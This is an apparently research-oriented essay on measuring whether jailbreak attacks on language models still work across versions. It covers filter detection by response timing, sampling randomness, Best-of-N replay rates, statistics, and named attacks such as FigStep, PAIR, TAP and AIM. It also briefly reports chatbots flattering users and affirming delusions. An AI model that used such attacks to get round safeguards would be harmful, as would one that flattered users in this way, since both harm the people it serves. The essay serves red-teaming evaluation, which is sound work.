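A filter that rejects a request before the model starts can reply quickly. Testers should measure the time until the first piece of the response arrives, not the total time, because a short refusal finishes sooner than a long answer even when the model wrote both. If harmless images of the same size get a first word after 1.2 seconds, but refusals consistently arrive after 0.2 seconds, a filter probably blocked the request before it reached the model.

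Similar response times for harmless and harmful requests would not rule out a filter, because it could run alongside the model or check the answer at the end. Times from different months are especially hard to compare, because a provider can speed up a model without changing its weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.2. Harmless and harmful requests should therefore alternate within the same session.

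Sending the same input through the app and the API can show that a refusal depends on the route, but not why, because the two may differ in model version, system prompt, filters and sampling settings all at once. The provider's safety testing of the two may also be at different stages. When OpenAI published its GPT-4o system card, outside testers had already tried near-final versions of the voice mode in the iPhone app, but their API testing was still under way.

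Together, these controls can narrow the possibilities. If the service answers a harmless picture normally but rejects the harmful version almost instantly with a content-filter code, an input filter is very likely responsible. If the harmful version gets a varied, relevant refusal after the usual delay, the model probably wrote it. Many cases will fall between these two, and the tester should record them as refusals of unknown origin.

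Testers should also repeat the controls throughout the test. While Hughes and colleagues were running their experiments, Cygnet began refusing more requests, including harmless ones. The researchers do not know why. A control run only at the start would have missed the change, and a tester might have attributed the extra refusals to the attack.

### The case for secrecy and for version numbers

Providers' main argument for keeping filters secret is that details help attackers. Someone who knows what a filter checks and what score blocks a request can design an input that scores lower. FigStep supports this argument. After OpenAI disclosed that it read text in GPT-4V's images, the FigStep team built a variant aimed at that check, which doubled their success rate.

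But secrecy gives only limited protection. GraySwan had not disclosed all of Cygnet's defences, but Hughes and colleagues guessed how one might work and wrote their system prompt accordingly. The attack's success rate rose sharply, although they could not confirm that their guess was the reason.

A provider could help testers without revealing how its filters are designed by publishing a version number for each one. Each response might include the version numbers of the input and output filters, and the provider would change a number whenever an update altered what that filter blocks. If an attack stopped working while both numbers and the model snapshot stayed the same, the tester would have less reason to suspect a patch. A patch would be a plausible explanation if a filter's number had changed, but the tester would still need to rule out chance and differences in the test.

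Attackers could take a new filter version number as a sign that it might be worth trying again, but they can already find out by resending old attacks, which takes little effort. Honest testers would benefit more, because they need to know whether two results months apart came from the same filters. A provider worried about revealing an urgent fix could publish the change after a short delay.

The harder problem is deciding which updates should get a new filter number. OpenAI's system fingerprints changed so often that a mismatch revealed little about the model, and filter numbers would be just as unhelpful if they changed with every minor software update. But if the provider ignored small updates, it could miss one that blocked the attack under test. The provider could run a fixed, private set of requests after each update and issue a new number if any of the filter's decisions changed.

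Publishing a filter's version number would reveal less than some companies already disclose. OpenAI has published how many forbidden pictures each layer of its image system catches, and Microsoft tells Azure customers whether a filter stopped the prompt or the answer. Security risk is therefore a weak reason to withhold the date a filter's rules and thresholds changed, though it is a good reason to withhold the rules and thresholds themselves.

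## Telling chance from a real change

Before suspecting a patch, a tester needs to know how often an attack would fail even if the model hadn't changed. That depends on the attack's per-query success rate and the number of queries in each test.

### Why identical requests get different answers

The software that runs a language model usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns. The temperature setting changes those probabilities. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1.

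Suppose a model has a 90% chance of starting with a token that leads to a refusal and a 10% chance of starting with one that leads to a harmful answer. At temperature 1, these chances stay the same. At 0.5, the software squares them to get 0.81 and 0.01, then rescales them so they add up to 1, which gives the harmful start a 1.2% chance. At 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so the model should refuse every time.

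A tester should use the same temperature as the original study, but users can't set it on some models. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes this restriction for GPT-5.

Even at temperature 0, answers can vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of this variation to how busy the server is. Server load can change the order in which numbers are added, and because computers round as they add, the order can change the result. For example, a computer may evaluate (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

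The same prompt can get different answers because a server processes users' requests together in batches, and the software divides up the arithmetic differently for different batch sizes. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. Many engineers had blamed parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines found that repeating the same calculation on the same chip gives exactly the same result.

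To measure the effect, the company asked an open-weight Qwen3 model the same harmless question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as Queens and eight as New York City. When the company changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the arithmetic, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test, an improved version of this software took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

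Results can also vary with hardware and software versions, and a provider may route identical requests to different machines. OpenAI returned many system fingerprints for a single GPT-4o snapshot, which suggests that this happens. Users of a closed model cannot control the batch, the hardware or the routing.

*Beyond Reproducibility* compared token probabilities across several chips and batch sizes. The variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. An attack is therefore more likely to give different results at temperature 0 when the model's probabilities of refusing and complying are close than when refusal is far more probable.

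Closed models also differ in how much their answers vary. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) asked two Anthropic models 20 harmless questions ten times each at temperature 0. The answers were identical 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### How often the same request gets a different verdict

Two answers can differ in wording and still both be refusals. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how often whether a model refused or complied changed when it answered the same request again. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to four small open-weight models. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and an AI judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

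Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests received more than one label. At a fixed temperature, the average share was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Many of the label changes were between refusal and partial compliance. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average share across all temperatures fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the majority verdict of five answers 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1. Both figures somewhat overestimate how well one test predicts another, because the single answer was one of the five.

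Some of the changes came from the judge. For 154 requests, Qwen 2.5 gave exactly the same answer five times at temperature 0, yet the judge gave mixed labels to nine of these 154 sets of identical answers. For Llama, this happened with only one of 643 sets. A tester can detect this problem by sending saved answers to the judge more than once.

Monteuuis and colleagues found that judge noise can greatly affect a published attack success rate (ASR). When they required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one, the ASR fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to 0, so it came from the judge and not from the model under attack. They nevertheless present the drop as evidence that jailbreak prompts work inconsistently.

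They also conclude that researchers need not report the target model's temperature, because changing it did not alter which attacks ranked highest. But it did change the ASR by up to 18 points, which could easily make a tester think that a provider had patched an attack.

### Best-of-N attacks rarely worked twice

Best-of-N Jailbreaking (Hughes et al., December 2024) exploits this randomness by altering each request until one version works. Its results describe models from 2024, but they are still some of the best evidence on how often a successful image or recording works again.

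The researchers used 159 requests from HarmBench. They varied the lettering and layout of a picture containing the request, and altered the sound of a spoken version. They tried up to 7,200 variations of each request at temperature 1, used GPT-4o to detect harmful answers, and checked the flagged answers by hand.

The attack succeeded on 56% of requests with GPT-4o's image input and about 71% with its voice interface, though the paper's introduction gives 72% for the latter. It is unclear whether the 71% covers all 159 requests or only the 74 that rate limits allowed in part of the study.

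Hughes and colleagues then sent each successful input again, 100 times for text and images and 200 times for audio. On average, these inputs produced another harmful answer only 30% of the time for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio.

The paper gives three different figures for text: 30% in the results section, 32% in a table caption and "approximately 20%" in the introduction. The six models listed in the table average 28.6%. At any of these rates, most single replays would fail.

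The disagreement at temperature 0 matters more. The caption gives an average of 47%, but the models in the table average 32.8%. According to the caption, lowering the temperature makes successful inputs much more reliable, but the individual models gain only about four points on average.

The averages also hide large differences between inputs. The 15% average for audio comes from a single model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. The median recording worked again only about 2% of the time, but a few reliable recordings raised the average. The average for GPT-4o images was 16.4%.

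Even a recording that sounds identical may not be an adequate substitute for the original. The software that changed the speed of the recordings had a random element, so rerunning it with the same settings produced slightly different files. With the new files, the average success rate fell from 14.57% to 9.66%.

### How many times to replay an input

If each try is independent and has the same chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

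1 − (1 − p)^k

If an attack's success rate is p = 0.15, a single replay fails 85% of the time even when the model hasn't changed. The chance that 20 replays all fail is 0.85²⁰, or about 4%.

| Per-query success rate | Chance that one replay fails | Chance of at least one success in 20 | Replays needed for a 95% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (average for text) | 70% | 99.9% | 9 |
| 25% (average for images) | 75% | 99.7% | 11 |
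| 15% (average for audio) | 85% | 96% | 19 |
| 2% (median for audio) | 98% | 33% | 149 |

An average can mislead a tester who has only one file, as the last two rows show. A typical recording from the audio study would need about 149 replays, rather than the 19 calculated from the average.

The formula also assumes that tries are independent. Hughes and colleagues found that at temperature 0, each text input tended to work either nearly always or almost never. Thirty refusals at temperature 0 may therefore be little more evidence than one. Replays sent within a few seconds may also reach the same machine under similar load, so it is safer to spread them over several hours.

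### Comparing tests with different attempt budgets

The formula works for one input with a known success rate, but a published ASR covers many requests, and some are much easier than others. The GPT-4o text results from Hughes and colleagues show how much this matters. The last column below shows their result after 50 tries extrapolated to more tries, as if every request were equally difficult.

| Tries per request | Measured ASR | ASR if all requests were equally difficult |
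|---|---|---|
| 50 | 41.8% | 41.8% |
| 100 | 49.4% | 66.1% |
| 250 | 58.8% | 93.3% |
| 1,000 | 74.4% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 88.7% | over 99.9% |

The real ASR rises much more slowly because the easy requests succeed early and the hard ones remain. Someone who assumed all requests were equally hard would expect 66% from a test with 100 tries, get 49%, and wrongly conclude that the model had become safer.

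Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer a better way to convert between budgets. They assume that the success rates of individual requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. They first try each request n times and count the successes. From these counts they estimate α, which depends on how many requests have success rates close to zero. The predicted ASR for a larger budget N is then

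1 − (1 − ASR after n tries) × (n/N)^α

With 100 tries per request, predictions for 1,000 tries were off by less than two percentage points on average, compared with 12 points for a simpler method. The estimate of α applies only to the requests, attack, model and judge that produced it. Calculating it also requires the number of successes for each request, which many papers do not publish.

Allowing more attempts can change which attack looks stronger. Feng and colleagues found that a rival attack on GPT-4.1-mini beat random text alterations on the first try, but the random alterations were ahead by the fifteenth.

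Some published comparisons are misleading because they sampled more answers per request for one method than for another. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported an 89% ASR for its own method, based on 392 answers per request, and 31% for a rival, based on only one.

The baseline also needs the same number of tries as the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent harmful requests to Llama 2 7B up to 50 times each, with no jailbreak and at a high temperature, and 83% succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of that model reached 88%, although with a different judge. An attack can therefore seem very effective when most of the gain comes from asking repeatedly.

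Temperature can affect the ASR for many tries without affecting the ASR for one. In the same experiments, the single-try ASR stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while the ASR for 49 tries rose. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed, but gave a small chance of success to others that had almost never succeeded. Repeating those requests 49 times made them more likely to succeed at least once.

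The judge's mistakes also add up. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, a request that never gets a harmful answer still has a 10% chance of counting as a success after ten tries, and a 63% chance after 100. In an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, Llama 2 answered 50 unaltered harmful requests 100 times each. A rule that looked for refusal phrases counted every request as a success, but a stricter AI judge counted only half. This is why the manual review in the Best-of-N study was important.

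### What FigStep's 34% means for a single try

FigStep's 34% success rate on GPT-4V probably means that 17 of 50 questions got at least one harmful answer in ten tries. Chen and colleagues' later test apparently used one try per question, so a reader needs to know what single-try rate the 34% implies before comparing the two results.

The answer depends on how the successes were spread across the questions. If every question had the same per-query success rate p, then

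1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.34, so p = 1 − 0.66^(1/10) ≈ 4.1%

This is the lowest average success rate that could produce the 34%. If the rates differ between questions, the average must be higher, because raising the rate of a question that already succeeds often adds little to its chance of at least one success in ten tries.

The average can be at most 34%, because any question that succeeds on its first try has also succeeded within ten. It would reach 34% if 17 questions succeeded on every try and the other 33 never did.

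The truth is probably between these extremes. If 17 questions each had a 30% chance of success per try and the rest had none, ten tries would give an ASR of about 33%, while a single try would give about 10%. Because some of FigStep's questions asked only for ordinary advice, the rates probably differed between questions, and the average was probably above 4.1%.

Chen and colleagues measured a success rate of 8.73% by looking for refusal phrases, which is within the range of 4% to 34%. Converting that rate to ten tries gives between 9% and 60%. On this measure, the difference in tries alone could explain the gap between the two studies.

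Their Llama Guard result of 0.07% remains far too low to match, because even ten tries would raise it to no more than 0.7%.

### How precise a published rate is

Even with the same budget, two tests of an unchanged system will rarely give exactly the same ASR. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate, using a method that should capture it in about 95% of repeated tests. For success rates, Monteuuis and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval because it still works when a rate is close to 0% or 100%. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a study of jailbreak defences, uses it too. If p̂ is the measured rate and n the number of trials, the interval is

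[p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The interval runs from about 68% to 85% for the spoken attack on the ChatGPT app, which succeeded in 70 of 90 trials, and from 22% to 48% for FigStep, which succeeded in 17 of 50.

However, the 90 voice trials were not independent. Shen and colleagues combined 30 questions with three stories, and a question that succeeded with one story may have been more likely to succeed with the others. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, warns that the Wilson interval becomes less reliable when attempts are related or some cases are harder than others.

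A common correction divides the number of trials by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of trials per question and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If ρ were 0.5, the 90 trials would be worth 45 independent ones, and the interval would widen to 64% to 87%. If all three stories always gave the same result for a question, there would be only 30 independent trials, and the interval would be 60% to 89%. The published totals do not show the results for each question, so nobody can calculate ρ from them.

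Monteuuis and colleagues' own study has the same problem. They count five runs of an attack on the same request as five independent trials, so their intervals are probably too narrow.

A test with no successes does not prove that an attack has stopped working. After 0 successes in 30 independent tries, the upper limit on the success rate is about 10%. At a true rate of 10%, all 30 tries would fail about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰), so higher rates are hard to believe. Dividing 3 by the number of tries gives a quick estimate of this limit.

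How strongly those 30 failures suggest a change depends on the attack's original success rate. If the attack used to work 15% of the time, an unchanged model would produce 30 failures in a row less than 1% of the time, so the failures are strong evidence of a change. If it used to work 2% of the time, like the median recording in the Best-of-N study, an unchanged model would produce them 55% of the time.

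### How many trials it takes to detect a fall

The number of trials should be large enough to detect the change that the tester cares about. For an original rate p₁ and a later rate p₂, the approximate number of independent trials needed in each test is

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from two common choices: a 5% risk of reporting a change when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a fall from 30% to 15%, the calculation is

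7.85 × (0.21 + 0.1275) / 0.0225 ≈ 118

so each test needs roughly 120 independent trials. A smaller change takes many more. Detecting a fall from 30% to 20% takes about 290 trials per test, and a fall from 5% to 2.5% about 900.

A later tester can add trials to the new test but not to the original. If the original study had 50 trials and a true success rate of 30%, then even with unlimited new trials, the tester would detect a fall to 15% only about two times in three, because the original result would still be uncertain.

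The tester must also decide what counts as a trial. *Cortex* treats an attack that adapts over several steps as one trial, because each step depends on the last. A Best-of-N run with 7,200 tries on one request likewise gives one result if the tester measures only whether any try succeeded.

Replaying one image or recording 120 times is a useful test of whether that file still works, because each replay can count as a trial. Testing whether a method works requires many different requests. Trying 12 requests ten times each also uses 120 queries, but if ρ, the correlation between tries of the same request, is 0.5, they provide only about as much evidence as 22 independent trials. Trying 120 different requests once each gives much stronger evidence about the method, provided that the original study also reported a single-try rate.

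## How attack success changes from one model version to the next

When an attack is repeated and its success rate drops by more than chance can explain, a new model version is an obvious possible cause. To measure how attack success changes between versions, some researchers replay saved inputs on every version, while others regenerate the attack for each one. The two methods can give very different results. Most of this work covers text attacks on models from 2023 and 2024.

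### GPT-3.5 before and after an alias moved

Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, compared 17 text jailbreaks on eight models with 160 harmful questions. Every two weeks, they also repeated the attacks that need no access to a model's weights, through OpenAI's aliases for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. During these tests, on 16 February 2024, OpenAI moved the GPT-3.5 alias from a June 2023 snapshot to one from January 2024.

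After the move, every attack except one became less successful. Human-written jailbreaks shared online largely stopped working, as did most attacks that disguise a request by encoding or translating it. Three automated methods held up fairly well. GPTFuzz makes random changes to human-written jailbreaks, while PAIR and TAP use a second AI model to rewrite a request after seeing how the target responds. The GPT-4 alias stayed on the same snapshot throughout, and only two attacks on it became less successful, both slightly.

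Chu and colleagues do not say whether they ran the three automated methods from scratch every two weeks. They probably did, since these methods normally build a prompt for each question and target. If so, the methods kept working after the update partly because they could adapt to it, while the shared jailbreak texts stayed the same.

The researchers also saw small ups and downs after the move and suspected further unannounced updates to GPT-3.5. Chance could also produce small changes, because each question got only one answer and an AI judged it.

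Meta's open-weight Llama models show a similar pattern. Chu and colleagues tested three successive releases, and the table gives their success rates.

| Attack | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain questions) | 31% | 39% | 39% |
| AIM, a popular shared jailbreak text | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| Encoding the question | 11% | 0% | 1% |
| Translating the question into Zulu | 8% | 14% | 21% |
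| GPTFuzz | 41% | 31% | 25% |
| PAIR | 48% | 46% | 41% |
| TAP | 44% | 47% | 43% |

Llama 3 answered 39% of the questions when they were asked plainly but none when they were placed inside the shared AIM jailbreak text, so the text itself probably triggered refusals. The ChatGPT app behaved similarly when Shen and colleagues played it old jailbreaks with a harmless sum attached. So a tester who replays a famous jailbreak and gets a 0% success rate learns very little about how the model handles the underlying request.

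The translation attack became more successful with each release. Chu and colleagues suggest that more capable models are easier to attack this way because they understand rare languages and encodings better. The same could happen with pictures and sound. For example, an attack that failed because the model could not read small or distorted text might succeed on a later model that can.

The success rates of PAIR and TAP look very stable, but they are only slightly above the rates for plain questions. Even with no attack, six of the 16 question categories, including political campaigning and sexual content, had average success rates of 78% or more across the eight models. Questions like these keep an attack's measured success rate high even if the attack adds nothing. The Llama results are therefore better evidence that shared jailbreak texts become less effective than that automated methods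 stay effective.

### Replaying a prompt compared with building a new one

In another experiment, Chu and colleagues kept the target model the same and changed only which model the prompts were built for. They built one set for the target itself and another for Vicuna, an open-weight model with weak safeguards, then sent the Vicuna prompts to the target unchanged. The table shows the success rates for five methods, including LAA, which searches for an ending to add to a prompt, and DrAttack, which splits a request into pieces.

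| Method | GPT-3.5: new → replayed | GPT-4: new → replayed | Llama 3 8B: new → replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrAttack | 80% → 55% | 79% → 51% | 35% → 27% |
| GPTFuzz | 85% → 41% | 41% → 45% | 31% → 19% |
| LAA | 100% → 99% | 74% → 71% | 88% → 36% |
| PAIR | 62% → 43% | 80% → 40% | 46% → 27% |
| TAP | 81% → 73% | 71% → 63% | 47% → 35% |
| Plain questions | 44% | 38% | 39% |

New prompts did better than replayed ones in 14 of the 15 comparisons, succeeding 67% of the time on average, against 48%. On GPT-4, PAIR succeeded 80% of the time with new prompts and 40% with the replayed Vicuna prompts. Plain questions also succeeded about 40% of the time, so a tester who had only the Vicuna prompts would have concluded that PAIR hardly works on GPT-4.

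How much success a method loses when its saved prompts are replayed depends on the target model. LAA's saved prompts worked almost as well as new ones on both OpenAI models but lost more than half their success on Llama 3. On Llama 3, all five sets of replayed prompts did worse than plain questions.

Moving from Vicuna to GPT-4 is a bigger change than most updates, so these gaps probably overstate how much a saved prompt's success rate drops between two versions of the same model. They still show that replaying saved prompts and regenerating them can give different results even when nobody has patched anything.

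### Ten GPT snapshots

*Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2023; later extended to newer models) tested ten dated snapshots of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It apparently ran GPTFuzz, PAIR and TAP from scratch on each snapshot, at temperature 0, and repeated each test three times. The table shows how often each snapshot refused, so higher numbers mean better resistance.

| Snapshot | No attack | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP |
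|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 71% | 14% | 25% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 100% | 56% | 36% | 39% |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | 98% | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 54% | 21% | 50% | 63% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 91% | 34% | 55% | 69% |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | 85% | 54% | 68% | 79% |
| GPT-4, April 2024 | 69% | 14% | 63% | 72% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 54% | 22% | 11% | 21% |
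| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 68% | 46% | 22% | 28% |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 72% | 55% | 23% | 35% |

GPT-4o resisted all three attacks better with each snapshot, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 improved and then got worse. GPT-4's refusal rate against GPTFuzz rose from 21% to 54% over three snapshots, then fell to 14% in the fourth, so testing only the first and last would have missed the improvement.

The largest drop in refusals came with a new model. The April 2024 snapshot of GPT-4 refused 63% of PAIR's attacks, and the first GPT-4o snapshot, a month later, refused 11%. An attack that a tester had abandoned in April could have worked again in May.

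The GPT-3.5 snapshots that the alias pointed to before and after its February 2024 change had almost the same refusal rates against PAIR and TAP, which agrees with the stability Chu and colleagues saw. The November 2023 snapshot, which the alias skipped, was much more resistant.

That extra resistance may have come with worse performance on other tasks. On the simple task of deciding whether a film review was positive or negative, the November snapshot scored 19%, while the other two scored 87% and 74%. It often ignored the required answer format. Liu and colleagues suspect that new safety systems caused the poor performance. Some attacks may also have failed because the model followed instructions badly, since a jailbreak depends on the model doing what the prompt asks.

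The team trained the open-weight Qwen2 7B on about 20,000 safety examples to see whether safety training could cause such a trade-off. The model's refusal rate rose from 17% to 86% against PAIR and from 16% to 91% against TAP, while its score on the film reviews fell from 84% to 52%. A single round of ordinary safety training can therefore defeat most regenerated attacks, though the retrained model refused GPTFuzz only 44% of the time.

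A drop on a harmless task can also show that a model has changed. Liu and colleagues ran weekly tests of reading and classification, and scores on several tests shifted in the week the GPT-3.5 alias moved. The weekly tests did not include jailbreaks.

Comparing the studies by Liu and colleagues and by Chu and colleagues shows how risky it is to combine results from different papers. Three researchers worked on both studies, which apparently used the same 160 questions, judging instructions and June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4. If every answer that Liu and colleagues did not count as a refusal was a success, the two studies' success rates compare as follows.

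| Attack on GPT-4, June 2023 snapshot | Chu and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzz | 41% | 79% |
| PAIR | 80% | 50% |
| TAP | 71% | 38% |

The differences are between 30 and 38 percentage points, larger than most of the changes between snapshots, and they do not all go in the same direction. Settings such as the number of rewrites allowed could explain them. As with the two FigStep tests, evidence about versions has to come from one team running the same test in the same way on each version.

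### The same 726 prompts on two generations of multimodal models

The most detailed multimodal evidence comes from *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026), a study by researchers at Appen, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI. For the study, 26 experienced red teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) wrote 726 prompts about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. Half the prompts combined text with an image, and each of these had a text-only equivalent.

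Of the 363 multimodal prompts, 211 paired harmful text with a harmless image, 89 put harmful text inside the image (as FigStep does), and 63 paired a harmful image with harmless text.

The team sent all 726 prompts to four models through their official APIs, and later, in a second phase, sent the same prompts to a successor of each model. Each phase produced 2,904 answers. Raters, 17 in the first phase and 12 in the second, scored the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written it. They gave 82,256 ratings in total. The table shows the attack success rates from the paper's appendix.

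| Earlier model → successor | Multimodal prompts | Text-only prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 9% → 27% | 30% → 26% | 19% → 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5% → 19% | 12% → 20% | 9% → 19% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 61% → 50% | 63% → 60% | 62% → 55% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 47% → 35% | 31% → 33% | 39% → 34% |

The attacks became more successful on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and less successful on Mistral's and Alibaba's. Even so, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was still the hardest to attack of the four newer models, and Pixtral Large the easiest.

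In all four model families, the success rate changed more between versions for multimodal prompts (11 to 18 percentage points) than for text prompts (2 to 8). Studies of text jailbreaks may therefore underestimate how much an image attack's success rate can change.

An overall figure can hide differences between prompt types. GPT's 8-point rise combines an 18-point rise for multimodal prompts with a 4-point fall for text. If each prompt counts as one trial, chance could easily produce the 4-point fall but not the 18-point rise. Kaplan had a similar problem when retraining models on harmful advice. The effects were concentrated in a few kinds of behaviour, and an overall score covering seven kinds did not change in a preliminary test.

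#### Two sets of figures for the older models

The main text of the paper gives different success rates for the first four models. For GPT-4o, it reports 6.7% on multimodal prompts and 4.3% on text, instead of 9% and 30%. Using the main-text figures, the success rate of text attacks would have risen from about 4% on GPT-4o to 26% on GPT-5, instead of falling slightly from 30%.

The changes Ford and colleagues report for GPT (up 8 points overall, up 18 for multimodal prompts and down 4 for text) match the appendix. A separate statistical analysis of the ratings also fits the appendix better than the main text, because it found GPT-4o's answers to text prompts much more harmful than its answers to multimodal ones. The main text's figures probably come from an earlier calculation or a different way of counting.

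With either set, multimodal attacks became more successful on the GPT and Claude models and less successful on Pixtral. The improvement for Qwen is less certain because, in the main text, the older Qwen model has attack success rates of 36% and 32%, almost the same as its successor's.

#### What could have produced the changes besides the models

It is unclear how the team combined a dozen or more ratings of each answer into a single verdict of success or failure. If one rater seeing some harm was enough to count as a success, the first phase's success rates would be slightly inflated, because each answer in that phase had about 16 ratings instead of 12.

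The change of raters creates a larger uncertainty. If the second panel was stricter, all four successors would look more harmful than they were. The margins of error for the newer models are about four times as wide as for the older ones, probably because few or none of the raters took part in both phases. Stricter raters cannot explain why Pixtral and Qwen improved, but they could have hidden part of that improvement and exaggerated how much GPT and Claude got worse.

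It would have helped if the team had used one of the older open-weight models as an anchor, sending it the prompts again in the second phase and having the new panel rate its answers.

Fewer refusals may explain part of the increase for GPT and Claude. Ford and colleagues write that both successors refused outright far less often than the models they replaced. A model that refuses less often gives more answers that raters could find harmful, though it may also be more useful to people with legitimate questions.

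The size of this effect is hard to judge because the refusal figures also conflict. The main text reports that Claude models refused most often in both phases, but the appendix estimates that GPT-4o refused 83% of multimodal prompts outright, while Claude Sonnet 3.5 refused about 3%. If the appendix is right, most of GPT-4o's apparent resistance to image attacks came from outright refusals, which almost disappeared in GPT-5.

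The study compares models that the companies released under different names, so it does not measure silent updates. Some pairs also differ in more than age. Pixtral Large is bigger than Pixtral 12B, and Qwen Omni belongs to a different product line from Qwen VL Plus. Because GPT-5 dates from August 2025, the results cannot show how well the same prompts would work on GPT-6 Astra.

#### Why these saved prompts did not fade

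The shared jailbreak texts stopped working on GPT-3.5 and Llama. Ford and colleagues also replayed saved inputs, but their prompts became more successful on two of the four model families.

A likely reason is that Chu and colleagues' jailbreak texts were more public. They came from the most popular entries on a public website, where any AI company could find them and train a model to refuse them. Ford and colleagues' red teamers wrote new prompts, and the team has published only samples. A provider has less opportunity to block a specific input that few people have seen, so the input's success depends more on how the model handles harmful requests in general.

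No study here tested this explanation directly. A researcher could do so by writing a large set of image attacks, publishing a random half, and testing both halves on later versions of the same model. If the published half's success rate fell faster, publicity would be the cause.

### One unchanged name, tested twice

Two studies tested a model and tested it again later. Neither used jailbreaks, but both show how differently a system can behave under the same name.

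The ChatGPT-5 reversal that Kaplan describes comes from *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), which studied whether chatbots encourage delusions and conspiracy theories. An AI model played a trusting user in 14 conversations of 20 turns each, covering subjects such as vaccine conspiracies and the early signs of mania. Graders counted harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help. They also rated how strong each instance was.

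The team ran its tests in early October 2025 and compared the results with those from SpiralBench, an existing benchmark whose creator had used the same 14 opening messages in mid-August. Both accessed ChatGPT-5 through the alias gpt-5-chat-latest. In August the model showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. By October the ratio had reversed to about ten to one in favour of helpful behaviour.

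Both of those ratios come from GPT-5's judgments. Two human graders scored only the October conversations and found 2.6 times as much helpful as harmful behaviour. Like GPT-5's judgments, their scores showed that helpful behaviour was more common in October, but the size of the reversal depends heavily on the judge.

The same two tests also covered the alias chatgpt-4o-latest, whose results were about the same in August and October. If a difference in the test software or the judge had caused the reversal, it would probably have affected GPT-4o too. OpenAI had most likely moved the ChatGPT-5 alias to a new version, since it says the alias points to whichever snapshot ChatGPT currently uses.

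One of the two aliases that Kirgis and colleagues tested behaved consistently for two months. Their conclusion that safety testing is "practically for naught" when a model can change the next day therefore seems too strong. Test results for an alias may hold for some time, but testers can't know in advance how long.

Results also differed between the API and the ChatGPT app. In October, GPT-4o showed about 1.7 times as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app, and the app suggested outside help about 40 times as often. For ChatGPT-5, the gap was much smaller and in the opposite direction.

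The second study reports a change in a dated snapshot, which is more surprising. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) examines AI agents that adapt to feedback from another model, the evaluator, and scores how closely the agents' preferences follow the evaluator's. With gpt-4o-2024-08-06 as the evaluator, the score averaged about 1.2 over eight runs in May 2026. In eight runs of the same procedure in June, it was exactly zero every time.

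The researchers checked that the procedure and the model name were the same, and concluded that a silent update was the only plausible explanation. Chance cannot account for the difference, but eight scores of exactly zero could also come from a fault, such as software that no longer read the evaluator's answers correctly. A changed model would more likely give lower scores that still varied a little. Comparing saved raw answers from both months, or running a second model through the same software, could show whether the cause was an update or a fault.

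If the snapshot did change, it would also be a problem for the many jailbreak testers who use GPT-4o as a judge. A silent update to the judge could raise or lower an attack's measured success rate even if the model under attack stayed the same. Testers could detect this by having the judge rescore a batch of old answers before each new test.

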